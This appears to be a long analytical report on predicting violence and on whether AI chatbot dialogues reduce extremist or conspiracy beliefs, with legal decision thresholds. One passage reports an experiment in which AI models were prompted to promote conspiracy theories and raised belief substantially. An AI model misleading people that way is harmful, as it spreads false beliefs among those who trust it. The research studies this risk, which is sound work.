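Researchers have mostly tested these tools on people already known for extremism. Studies of ERG22+ used people convicted of extremist offences, and studies of TRAP-18 relied heavily on the files of known attackers. These studies can show that two assessors give similar ratings, or that the warning signs were present before past attacks. Neither finding gives an error rate for teenagers who have done nothing, which would require knowing how many harmless teenagers show the same signs.

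The difference in base rates makes the problem worse. The same invented test catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless people. If it is given to 1,000 prisoners, 10 of whom will attack after release, it flags 9 attackers and about 10 harmless prisoners, so nearly half of its flags are right. In the general population, fewer than one flag in 1,000 was right, because attackers are much rarer there. The error rate might well change too, because a sign that is rare among harmless prisoners, such as joking about massacres, could be common among harmless schoolboys.

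The missing evidence would be very hard to collect. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, researchers would have to assess a million people and follow them for ten years to observe about 10 attacks, which is too few to measure accuracy with any precision. This is a good reason not to expect a validated tool for the general population soon.

Wolfowicz and colleagues note that most tools for assessing radicalisation weight every item equally, because nobody has established how much each should count. They cite work by Klausen and colleagues suggesting that this can lead to many false positives. If low self-control and unemployment each add one point, a weak predictor can put someone over the threshold as easily as a strong one. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* notes that tools also differ in how explicitly they account for protective factors, meaning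 facts that lower the risk. An assessor who records the boy's interest in killers, but not his close family and weekend job, will overestimate the danger.

### Telling intent from jokes and fiction in chatbot conversations

A chatbot company has the user's own words, sometimes from many months of conversation. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, considers this an advantage. He said in *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (The Star, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times) that a search for how to make a bomb is cryptic on its own, while a conversation contains much more to judge. But he also said that false positives come from fiction writers, people engaging in fantasy, and researchers who invent credible threats to see how a chatbot responds.

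Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, thinks current models cannot reliably distinguish a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm. In *The chatbot murder guide* (Grenada Chronicle, 2026), an Al Jazeera article, he gave the examples of a novelist working out a murder plot and a graduate student studying dangerous pathogens. A company that sets its threshold for flagging too low may flag both. Barez's view of current models is an expert's judgement, not a measured error rate, and models are improving quickly. Even a better model could not always tell such users apart, because a novelist and a killer could type exactly the same question.

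Companies therefore add human judgement. OpenAI's automated system sends alerts to a channel called AutoInvestigator, which the company set up after a soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told The New York Times that judging a threat requires researching where the user lives, what he has posted elsewhere and whether he has the means to carry it out. Zadig is looking for evidence that doesn't depend on the wording of the original message.

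Livelsberger's chats show how easily a company can miss someone. Five days before the explosion, he asked ChatGPT how much of the explosive Tannerite he could legally buy and what calibre of gun would set it off. He also asked which phones he could activate without giving personal information. An OpenAI investigator looked for these messages only after the police had named him. Many recreational target shooters could have asked about Tannerite, and plenty of people want a private phone, so the messages would have looked less damning before the explosion.

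When a system has many users, even a tiny error rate can flag many harmless people. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to The Star. If a system with that many users wrongly flagged one harmless user in 100,000 each week, it would flag 8,000 people a week. That rate is hypothetical and far better than any in the table above. Mike German, a former FBI agent, warned that more reports might overwhelm the police.

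A case in San Francisco shows how little can be concluded from a single report. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic banned the account and told the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). According to the police report, Anthropic believed he meant to kill its employees. When The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, contacted the man, he said he had been joking. The police had not arrested or charged him when the Standard reported the case on 4 September. Anthropic said its safeguards process had worked as intended.

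The man's claim that he was joking is weak evidence that this was a false positive, because someone who was serious would probably say the same once the police knew about him. The absence of an attack doesn't prove it either, since the report itself may have deterred him. Contacting the police was reasonable given what Anthropic knew that weekend, because he had named a target and claimed to have a weapon. The 17-year-old has not named a target or claimed to have a weapon.

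The police could have checked the estimate better if they had seen the man's messages. Boguslaw, a reporter for *The American Prospect* who is critical of Anthropic's monitoring, points out that the company refused to share them with officers, citing its own policy. With only a summary, the officers couldn't easily judge the tone, the context or whether the man had joked like this before. They had to rely on Anthropic's interpretation, and he had supposedly threatened Anthropic's own staff.

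Two later cases are equally hard to score. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, reports that deputies in Florida arrested a woman at home after Anthropic passed on a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. According to Brinsa, she wrote the night after the alleged threat that she had a new gun, and later told investigators she used Claude as a diary. Prosecutors can charge someone for making a threat, so the felony charge against her does not show that she would have carried it out. In South Korea, police visited a man who had threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a chat with Claude, and Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* reports that they found no dangerous materials.

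Nobody can work out an error rate from these cases, which reached the news because Anthropic reported them. A rate would also require knowing how many users wrote similar things and what became of them. Brinsa found no public account of the threshold Anthropic's reviewers apply or of what happens to conversations that fall below it. The company could help by publishing how many conversations its system flags, how many its staff report and what the police find.

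### How estimates go wrong

Many predictions are based on what known attackers had in common. McCauley and Moskalenko describe one such study, of 117 homegrown jihadist terrorists, which found that political grievance against the West was the strongest common feature. The researchers recognised that many peaceful Muslims might share that grievance. Such studies measure the share of attackers who had a feature, but the teacher needs the share of people with the feature who will attack, which can be very different. Suppose 80% of the 10 invented attackers were loners, as were 100,000 of the country's million people. Then 8 of the 100,000 loners, or 0.008%, would attack.

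Hindsight also makes common traits look like warning signs. If 91% of people have homicidal thoughts and every attacker had them, having such thoughts raises a person's risk by only about a tenth. But after a shooting, a diary full of them would look like a missed warning. Comparing attackers with similar people who stayed peaceful is a much better method, though McCauley and Moskalenko say such studies are rare. In one by Bartlett and colleagues, both groups distrusted the government and many people in both had been through an identity crisis, so neither feature would help an official tell the groups apart.

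Leaving out the time period can make an estimate wrong by a large factor. In the invented country, the 9 flagged attackers strike over ten years. If they strike at an even rate, about 0.009% of the flagged group will attack in the first year, which is a tenth of the figure in the table. Similarly, if someone watches the boy for a month and sees nothing, that doesn't show that a ten-year prediction was wrong.

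A prediction about a person can change what that person does. If a counsellor sees everyone whom a tool flags, and the counselling works, fewer of them will attack and the tool will look less accurate than it is. Its designers might then discard a useful warning sign. A prediction can also make harm more likely. A boy who loses his friends and his school place because of one has less reason to avoid violence. Wolfowicz and colleagues warn that poorly chosen risk factors can stigmatise communities and so increase the risk of radicalisation. McCauley and Moskalenko write that heavy-handed policing can increase both terrorist violence and public sympathy for it.

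Officials can themselves give someone with violent beliefs the opportunity to act on them. Humam al-Balawi wrote furious jihadist posts online for months and, according to McCauley and Moskalenko, did nothing more until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. He then carried out a suicide bombing at a CIA base in Khost, Afghanistan. An estimate of his risk based only on his posts would have left out the trip that gave him access to his target.

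## Estimating how much the influence would reduce the harm

Even a high risk that the 17-year-old will hurt someone doesn't justify a measure unless the measure would lower that risk. Suppose officials knew that he had a one in ten chance of killing. A lecture that left the chance at one in ten would take up his time, single him out and protect nobody. The effect of a measure is the fraction by which it lowers the probability of the harm, so the lecture would have an effect of zero, and a measure that cut his chance to one in twenty would have an effect of a half. Any break-even calculation has to multiply the expected harm by this fraction to find the benefit to set against the measure's burden.

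Changing a belief prevents violence only if the measure changes the belief, the change lasts until the person would have acted, and the changed belief makes violence less likely. Suppose a conversation persuades 20% of future attackers, half of those stay persuaded, and staying persuaded makes an attack 25% less likely. The conversations would then prevent, on average, 2.5% of the attacks (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25). In the invented country of a million people, officials flagged 9 future attackers along with about 10,000 harmless people. They would have to talk to all of them to prevent, on average, less than a quarter of one attack.

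### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best evidence on the first link comes from experiments in which AI chatbots argue with people about conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, 2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then either argued against the theory or discussed something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. The conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

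In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had argued with the AI than among those who had discussed something else. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Belief in the first experiment had not rebounded significantly after ten days or after two months. It fell even among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, though only by about 6 points.

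Those figures come from the paper as first published, and its data have since been corrected. In 2026, the journal Science published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, down from 2,190. They still report that belief fell by about 20% and that there was an effect two months later. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for its article *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The finding is probably sound, even if some of the numbers change.

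Talking to an AI also weakened antisemitic conspiracy beliefs in a study of 1,224 Americans who held them (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*), and it improved attitudes towards Jews among people who had started out unfavourable. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud. Those who believed the claims most firmly changed their views most, although they also had the most room to change.

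### Which parts of the conversation matter

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the original treatment and then altered one feature at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants, and these were the main results:

| Change to the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| Participants know beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
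| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI tries to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its answers short | 13.8 |
| AI tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence differed reliably from the original. In a second experiment with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points after an unrelated one. A single message tailored to the person's theory had about 79% of the full conversation's effect. The researchers didn't follow up with participants in either experiment, so the results add no evidence about how long the change lasts.

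Because evidence was important to the method's success, the method may work less well on the 17-year-old. Facts can rebut the claims in a conspiracy theory, but his admiration for killers is largely a matter of what he values. When the AI couldn't use evidence, it mostly appealed to feelings. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. A teacher would probably try something similar with the boy.

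Appealing to the victims' suffering did little to change what people believed about 9/11 and similar events, but that suffering isn't evidence about who was responsible. The appeal might do more to weaken his admiration for a killer. Facts could also help if he admires the killer for standing up to bullies but the killer actually shot strangers. These experiments didn't test either approach on someone like him.

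### Whether secrecy makes persuasion work better

The experiment gives little support to the argument that the boy should be influenced secretly because he would stop listening if he knew. After adjusting for people's starting beliefs, Costello and colleagues estimated that warning them reduced the effect by 1.8 points. The data are consistent with anything from a reduction of about 6 points to an increase of about 2.5, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points. Openness may therefore weaken persuasion somewhat, but it is very unlikely to destroy it. The researchers put the probability that at least half the effect survives at 97% or more.

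Pretending to be human doesn't seem to make an AI more persuasive either. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), belief fell by similar amounts whether the 955 participants thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert.

However, these experiments tested mild secrecy. Even without the warning, participants in *Just the Facts* knew that they had joined a study and were talking to an AI. The warning was mild too. "This AI will try to change your mind about the moon landing" is easier to hear than "we're worried you might kill someone", which could put the boy off completely.

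A more serious argument for secrecy is that it reaches people who would refuse an open offer. If only 5% of people would agree to talk, a secret approach that reached everyone could have up to 20 times the effect without being any more persuasive. But all of the added effect would come from people who would have refused, and the right to freedom of thought should protect their choice to refuse. The effect would also be 20 times as large only if those people were as easy to persuade as the people who accept, and they may well be harder. Even if a large enough benefit could excuse deceiving the boy, these experiments don't show one.

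### From changed beliefs to less violence

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the third link. It reports two experiments on Americans with conspiratorial views of recent events. The first had 472 participants and ran in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. The second had 1,042 and followed the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The researchers assigned half the participants to argue about the conspiracy with one of Google's Gemini models, a quarter to read a list of facts and a quarter to debate cats and dogs with the AI. In both experiments, belief fell by about 7 points more in the group that argued about the conspiracy than in the group that debated pets.

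In the Kirk experiment, participants also answered four questions about political violence, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Two asked whether their own party's supporters were justified in using violence, either to advance their goals or if the other party won the next presidential election. The others asked whether it was acceptable to threaten the other party's leaders or to frighten its ordinary supporters online. The argument about the conspiracy had no significant effect on average support, which was 12.1 after the argument, 12.0 after the pet debate and 9.9 after the list of facts.

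The conversation therefore weakened the conspiracy belief without reducing support for violence. The belief may have had little to do with anyone's support for violence. Alternatively, the researchers suggest, support was already close to the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall. An experiment on people who score 70 or 80 would be far more informative, but few people in an ordinary survey score that high.

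Other experiments also found changes in attitudes but little sign of changes in conduct. In the second of the original 2024 experiments, people who had argued with the AI were more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their conspiracy theory. Their intention to join protests supporting the theory was already low, and it fell slightly but not significantly.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one party or the other. When the chatbot agreed with participants on an issue, the gap between their warmth towards the two parties narrowed by about 5 points more if it claimed to support the opposing party than if it claimed to support their own. Their willingness to justify political violence did not change meaningfully.

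The greater warmth was gone when the researchers surveyed people again at least four weeks later. This weakens the case for the second link, because the two-month effect on conspiracy beliefs may not extend to other attitudes. Perhaps people retain a fact that damaged their theory more easily than a friendlier feeling, and the boy's admiration for killers may be closer to a feeling than to a theory.

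The follow-ups to the Trump and Kirk experiments gave mixed results. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on his property, and prosecutors later charged him with attempted assassination. Participants who had argued with the AI were less likely to think that only a powerful few would know the truth about this new incident. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about a later attack on a church in Michigan and found no significant effect. General belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower, but the difference was no longer significant after they adjusted for which participants had returned. The follow-ups measured other beliefs, so they don't show whether participants' original change of mind lasted.

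Measuring violence itself would be much harder. In the invented country, about 1 in 1,100 flagged people will attack within ten years. If a programme halved that risk, researchers would need to follow about 52,000 flagged people in the programme and another 52,000 outside it for ten years to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Few programmes will ever be that big. Researchers could instead study more common events, such as threats, weapons offences or joining a violent group, but each is an imperfect guide to killing.

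### Counting clicks and replies

Programmes aimed at people looking for extremist material are more likely to reach those who might cause harm. One example is the Redirect Method, a search advertising programme that Jigsaw piloted in 2016 with Moonshot, a company that works on online harms. The European Commission (2023) describes the method as directing people to existing material, some of which was not made to counter extremism.

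Moonshot's early figures look encouraging by advertising standards. According to Axios' *'Redirecting' extremists away from radical content* (2018), the method worked on 1,300 people in 56,000 attempts, or 2.3%, 20% better than the average Google search advertisement. Axios also noted that redirecting someone once does not mean that person has been dissuaded. A larger deployment covered every county in the United States between May and November 2019. The Washington Institute, a think tank, reports that the advertisements were shown more than 200,000 times and drew over 4,000 clicks from people searching for white supremacist content and over 500 from those searching for Islamist extremism.

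Nobody can tell from a click whether the person watched the video, believed it or went back to his original search. Some of those who clicked may have been journalists or students. But clicks do give planners some evidence of what people will accept. Moonshot also advertised mental health services to people searching for extremist content, and they were 48% more likely to click than a comparison group. Those searching for the most violent material were 115% more likely. An open offer of help may therefore attract some of the people who worry the authorities most, but Axios gives no figures for how many received help.

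One-to-one approaches, such as the Facebook pilots that offered conversations to people with extremist views, have a similar problem. Their organisers usually want to keep someone talking long enough for doubts to form, and they can measure this by the number of replies and the length of exchanges. But someone who writes back every night for a week to defend their cause would also look like a success by that measure.

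Most evaluations of counterspeech rely on reach and engagement, according to a summary of work on better measures carried by VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism. Facebook and groups working against extremism have tried A/B tests, which show different material to different users and compare what they do next. Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* (2019) reports that the research organisation RAND advises looking for clear changes in what potential sympathisers think and feel. Even that standard would cover only the first link and perhaps the second.

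Randomised trials, which compare people who receive a programme with similar people who don't, would be much better evidence. RAND's *Evaluating Programs That Counter Violent Extremism* reports that evaluators have not used them extensively in this field. The US State Department asked RAND to run such trials in Nigeria, Indonesia and the Philippines.

Claims of success have sometimes exceeded the evidence. In *The Challenge and the Potential Promise of AI*, Millar (2026) calls some AI programmes that send tailored messages to people at risk "proven", but gives no data on what happened to those people. His example is a system in Alberta that helps send public safety resources to the right place, not one that tries to change people's minds.

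### When influence makes things worse

A programme can also do more harm than good, even if it rarely backfires, because harmless people greatly outnumber attackers. If officials talked to all the flagged people in the invented country and cut the risk among the 9 future attackers by 10%, they would prevent 0.9 attacks on average. But if the experience turned one in 10,000 of the harmless people into an attacker, it would add one attack, which is more than the programme prevented. A survey of a few thousand people could not detect a backfire that rare.

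The experiments do show milder kinds of resistance. In *Just the Facts*, some of the people whose belief hadn't fallen complained that the AI was biased or untrustworthy. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit during the argument about the conspiracy, compared with 3 in the pet debate, which had about half as many participants. Kim and colleagues found that people were less satisfied with conversations that challenged their expectations. These participants were paid volunteers who could leave whenever they liked, and a boy who can't leave might react much more strongly.

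Some influence improves one outcome and worsens another. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue about politics with a chatbot or write an essay alone. Those who defended their own views against the chatbot came to see less difference between their own side and the other, but their support for democratic norms fell relative to people who wrote essays defending their own views. Only 58 people wrote essays of any kind, so the fall could be due to chance, but anyone who measured only feelings towards opponents would have missed it.

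The person or AI doing the influencing may also be wrong. In 34 conversations after Kirk's death, the AI told participants that nobody had murdered him. If a chatbot made a similar mistake with the 17-year-old, he would have a good reason to ignore everything else it told him.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models that argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative. Corrections later reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to mislead. An effective tool for changing minds could therefore also spread false beliefs if the school or ministry using it is mistaken about what people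 should believe.

People may also learn to hide their views. The boy chose to tell his teacher that he admires mass killers. If the school responds by ordering him onto a course, he and his friends will probably say less next time, and the teacher will lose the early warnings that made a conversation possible. Millar warns that governments can use the same profiling that finds people at risk of extremism to target dissenters and minorities. This gives members of those groups a sensible reason to keep quiet, whether or not they pose any danger.

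Hiding also makes the effect harder to measure. An anonymous volunteer has little reason to lie about whether he still thinks the moon landing was faked, but the boy has a strong reason to tell the school that he no longer admires killers if his place there depends on it. A high success rate from a compulsory course is therefore weaker evidence than the same rate from a voluntary one.

### Why likely attackers may differ from volunteers

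The participants in these experiments were mostly Americans who took online surveys for money. Those in the *Just the Facts* experiments didn't know beforehand that the topic was conspiracy theories, so they hadn't come looking for a debate, and few left when they found out. But they had agreed to answer questions from strangers and kept going when an AI contradicted them. Costello and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they didn't know whether the method would work on people active in conspiracy groups, and that they doubted many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a chatbot.

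Some evidence suggests that commitment alone doesn't make people impossible to persuade. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, the quarter of people whose friends and family most supported their theory still changed their beliefs by about 7 points more than similar people in the comparison group. People with little trust in AI also changed their beliefs, though less than others. But these results may not apply to members of a group that expects them to kill, which is very different from having a friend who agrees that the government is hiding aliens.

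The average effect is a poor guide to the effect on future attackers, because they make up so little of any sample. In the invented country, they are 9 of the 10,009 people flagged. If a conversation lowered belief by 10 points among the harmless people and had no effect on the attackers, the average would still be almost exactly 10 points. The people easiest to talk out of a belief might well be those who would never have acted on it.

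No direct evidence supports any of the three links for people likely to commit violence. The first has some indirect support from strongly committed believers, and the second rests mainly on a two-month follow-up about conspiracy theories. The third has the least support, since the AI experiments that included questions about political violence found no useful change. An open conversation with the 17-year-old is still worth trying, because it would burden him little and might help. But the school has no basis for claiming that a compulsory course would make him less likely to kill.

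## Weighing the severity of the harm against its probability

A measure that seldom prevents harm may still be worth its burden if the harm is severe enough. A one in a thousand chance that the 17-year-old will fire into a full canteen is a good reason to offer him a counsellor today. The same chance that he will punch somebody is no reason to do anything, since most boys his age probably pose a bigger risk than that.

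In *Harm to Others*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that the graver a possible harm is, the less probable it has to be before the state may prohibit conduct that risks it. The value of the conduct matters too, so an ambulance driver may take risks that a joyrider may not.

The rule addresses the question Mill left open. Feinberg's essay *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* describes a version of the harm principle that covers "the unreasonable risk of harm" as well as harm itself. The rule helps explain what makes a risk unreasonable, but it gives no figures. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) admitted that additions like this one deprive the harm principle of its "normative neutrality". Somebody has to decide how much a freedom is worth before weighing it against a risk.

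### Hand's formula, from barges to speech

The best-known formula for weighing the severity of a harm against its probability comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, in which the American appeal judge Learned Hand (1947) had to decide whether a barge's owner shared the blame for its sinking. In January 1944 the *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour when two men from a tug adjusted its lines. The barge broke loose, hit a tanker's propeller and sank. The man who was supposed to look after it had gone ashore 21 hours earlier.

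Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the injury it would cause. The probability is higher in a storm or a crowded harbour. The burden matters because a barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He put no numbers into the formula, but concluded that the owner should have kept someone on board during daylight working hours.

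The formula has no term for how well a precaution works, though Hand allowed for this when he divided the damages. A man on board could not have kept the barge at the pier, because the tug's men would have ignored him, so the owner could recover the full cost of the collision. But a man on board could have noticed the leak and called for pumps, so the owner had to bear a third of the cost of the sinking.

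Three years later, Hand applied similar reasoning to speech. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Dennis et al* (1950), he upheld the convictions of leaders of the American Communist Party for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Under Supreme Court precedent, the state could punish such speech only if it created a "clear and present danger". According to Shapiro's *Dennis v. United States 341 U.S. 494 (1951)*, the government had presented no evidence of a present danger of revolution, so Hand restated the test. He wrote that courts should ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the interference with speech needed to avoid it. The University of Baltimore's teaching notes, *Dennis v. United States*, suggest that Hand was following precedent and privately preferred a more protective test he had used years before.

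Hand treated the probability of the harm as a question of fact, but he saw weighing that risk against the loss of free speech as a choice between conflicting interests. Setting any threshold involves both. A statistician could estimate the 17-year-old's risk but could not calculate how much of his privacy should be given up to reduce it.

His estimate of the probability was loose. He cited the party's discipline, its thousands of members and the recent crisis over Berlin, and could hardly imagine a more probable danger short of the eve of war. Much of this evidence concerns the chance of war with the Soviet Union, not the chance that the defendants' teaching would bring down the government.

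The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions in 1951. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four justices, adopted Hand's wording but refused to make the probability of success the criterion, because even a doomed attempt at revolution would do serious damage. This changes the harm being weighed from a successful revolution to an attempt, which is more likely but far less harmful if it fails. A court may weigh either harm by its own probability, but it cannot combine the gravity of a successful revolution with the probability of an attempt.

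Justice William Douglas dissented. The defendants had taught mainly from four books that libraries could lawfully keep, so he thought their crime depended on whether they believed what they taught. He called American Communists "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas" and found no evidence in the trial record that they had any chance of success. He was therefore objecting partly to the majority's use of a formula about probability without evidence of the probability. The Court later adopted a much stricter test for punishing such speech in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969).

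### The break-even rule

Attempts to change someone's beliefs often fail, so Hand's formula needs one more term to apply to them. Let *p* be the probability that a person will cause the harm if nobody intervenes, *H* the severity of the harm, *e* the effect of the measure, and *C* its burden on each person subjected to it. *H* and *C* must be in the same unit.

Without the measure, the expected harm from that person is *p* × *H*. The measure removes a fraction *e* of this, so its benefit is *e* × *p* × *H*. It pays only if the benefit is greater than *C*, which means that

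*p* > *C* ÷ (*e* × *H*)

For example, if a harm is 1,000 times as bad as the burden and the measure always works, the threshold is 0.1%. If the measure works one time in ten, the threshold rises to 1%. A measure that works one time in 2,000 would have a threshold of 200%, so it would not be justified even if the harm were certain.

The rule also implies that officials must influence, on average, 1 ÷ (*p* × *e*) people to prevent one harm. The measure is worthwhile only if the total burden on those people is less than *H*.

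### Counting only the mistakes

Legal scholars often use a different formula, which John Kaplan proposed in 1967 for criminal trials. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, examines whether it can also set a threshold for preventive sanctions. Kaplan considered only the two possible mistakes. If officials act, they make a mistake only when the person is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If they hold back, the expected cost is *p* × *H*. Acting is therefore better when

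*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, then *C* is 10, *H* is 1 and the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. Many scholars take this as a rough figure for proof beyond reasonable doubt.

With the same numbers, the break-even rule would set the threshold at 1,000% even if the measure always worked, so no court could convict anyone. Kaplan's formula avoids this because it does not count the burden that punishment places on the guilty, which makes sense if they deserve it. But someone who has not yet harmed anyone has done nothing to deserve the burden, even if he would have killed later. Similarly, Stevenson and Mayson argue in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* that the harm of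 detention before trial must count in full, because the law forbids punishing people who have not been convicted.

Kaplan's formula also assumes that acting always prevents the harm. This is close to true of detention, at least for harm outside the prison while the person is locked up, but far from true of persuasion. When the burden is small compared with the harm, this assumption affects the threshold much more than the choice of whose burdens to count. If the harm is 1,000 times as bad as the burden, Kaplan's threshold is just under 0.1%, almost the same as the break-even threshold for a measure that always works. If the measure works only one time in ten, the break-even threshold is ten times as high, about 1%.

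In 1971, Laurence Tribe proposed a formula for the threshold that includes the two correct outcomes as well as the two mistakes. It divides the loss from acting against a harmless person by the sum of that loss and the gain from acting against a dangerous one. If the loss is *C* and the gain is *e* × *H* − *C*, they add up to *e* × *H*, so the threshold is *C* ÷ (*e* × *H*), which is the break-even rule.

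Taking the value of correct outcomes into account can change a threshold substantially. Jellema cites work by Larry Laudan and Harry Saunders showing that proposals which all accept Blackstone's ratio give thresholds anywhere from 55% to 95%, depending on how they value correct verdicts. One such proposal assigns 1 to a correct conviction, 0 to a correct acquittal, −1 to a false acquittal and −10 to a false conviction, which gives a threshold of 10 ÷ 12, or 83%.

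Jellema considers a fictional sanction that sends repeat violent offenders to a treatment centre for up to two years. Reversing Blackstone's ratio, so that missing a dangerous person is ten times worse than detaining a harmless one, gives a threshold of about 10%. Jellema rejects this as far too low and notes that the reversed ratio came from comparing a killing with three days in hospital. Most violence is less serious than killing, and two years is much longer than three days. Treating a wrongful detention as 70% as bad as missing a dangerous person raises the threshold to around 50%.

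This method, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium, means adjusting principles and judgements until they agree. It makes the assumptions easy to challenge, but the calculation can't serve as independent evidence for 50%, because Jellema revised the inputs after disliking the first result of 10%. That result was still useful because it exposed a bad comparison.

### Two invented cases

In the first case, a screening test has flagged people who each have a 0.09% chance of killing someone, the figure from the invented country of a million people. A conversation lowers that chance by 10%. Officials would have to talk to about 11,100 people to prevent one killing. Without the conversations, about ten of those people would kill someone, and the conversations would stop one of the ten.

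In the second case, each person has a 20% chance of killing someone, perhaps because he has bought a rifle and written a list of names, and the measure lowers that chance by a quarter, to 15%. Out of 20 such people, on average four would kill without the measure and three with it, so officials need to influence only 20 people to prevent one killing.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of killing, *p* | 0.09% | 20% |
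| Effect of the measure, *e* | 10% | 25% |
| People influenced for each killing prevented | About 11,100 | 20 |
| Largest burden per person, as a share of the harm | 1/11,100 | 1/20 |
| The same burden, if a killing costs 40 years of life | About 32 hours | 2 years |

The last row counts a killing as the loss of 40 years of life and leaves out the victim's family, the injured and the fear that follows. On that low estimate, the first case would still justify an hour with a counsellor, even an awkward one. It would not justify a police file that loses a harmless teenager a job, or a year in which his classmates treat him as a future murderer, because either would probably be worse for him than losing 32 hours.

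If the feared attack would kill ten people and the course lowers the risk by 10%, the largest burden in the first case rises to about 13 days, which might cover a compulsory course. If the course lowers the risk by only 1%, the largest burden falls back to 32 hours, and nobody has shown that such a course has any effect. The calculation also leaves out the resources needed to run the programme. One counsellor would need more than six years of full-time work to spend an hour with each of 11,100 people.

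In the second case, weighing severity against probability would by itself allow a very burdensome measure, such as months of compulsory supervision. Whether rights rule out such measures is a separate question. But influence alone would be a poor response, because three of the four future killers would still kill. Taking away the rifle would probably save more lives and leave all 20 people free to think what they like.

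### How much risk people say they accept

These calculations need a figure for the burden relative to the harm. Researchers have tried to get one by surveying people, or have asked them directly for the threshold. Monahan and Silver (2003), in *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management*, surveyed 26 judges about short-term civil commitment, the holding of someone in a psychiatric hospital as a danger to others. The judges saw five classes of risk from a large study of psychiatric patients and chose the lowest class at which they would commit someone. Their answers varied greatly, but as a group they chose the third class, in which people had a 26% likelihood of committing a violent act.

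The third class was also the middle option, which may have influenced the judges. An earlier experiment gives reason to suspect this. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan showed 191 young adults, mostly students, 32 descriptions of invented psychiatric patients. For each one, participants estimated the probability that the patient would harm someone within three years. They then said whether the patient was dangerous and whether to use coercion if the patient refused to go into hospital.

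About half the participants gave their estimates on a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The others used a scale with several options for small probabilities, ranging from below 1 in 1,000 to "greater than 40%". Slovic and Monahan then repeated the experiment with 137 forensic clinicians, using eight of the descriptions.

| | Scale from 0 to 100% | Scale with small options |
|---|---|---|
| Young adults: average estimate of harm | 44% | 12% |
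| Young adults: patients they would coerce | 49% | 40% |
| Young adults: median threshold for coercion | 60% | 20% |
| Clinicians: average estimate of harm | 41% | 19% |
| Clinicians: patients they would coerce | 35% | 35% |

The thresholds come only from participants whose answers fitted a clear cut-off. Changing the scale lowered the median threshold from 60% to 20% but had much less effect on how many patients participants wanted to coerce. On both scales, the median threshold lay about 60% of the way along, and participants ranked the patients in nearly the same order. They seem to have had a fairly stable sense of which patients were more dangerous, but not of what the percentages meant.

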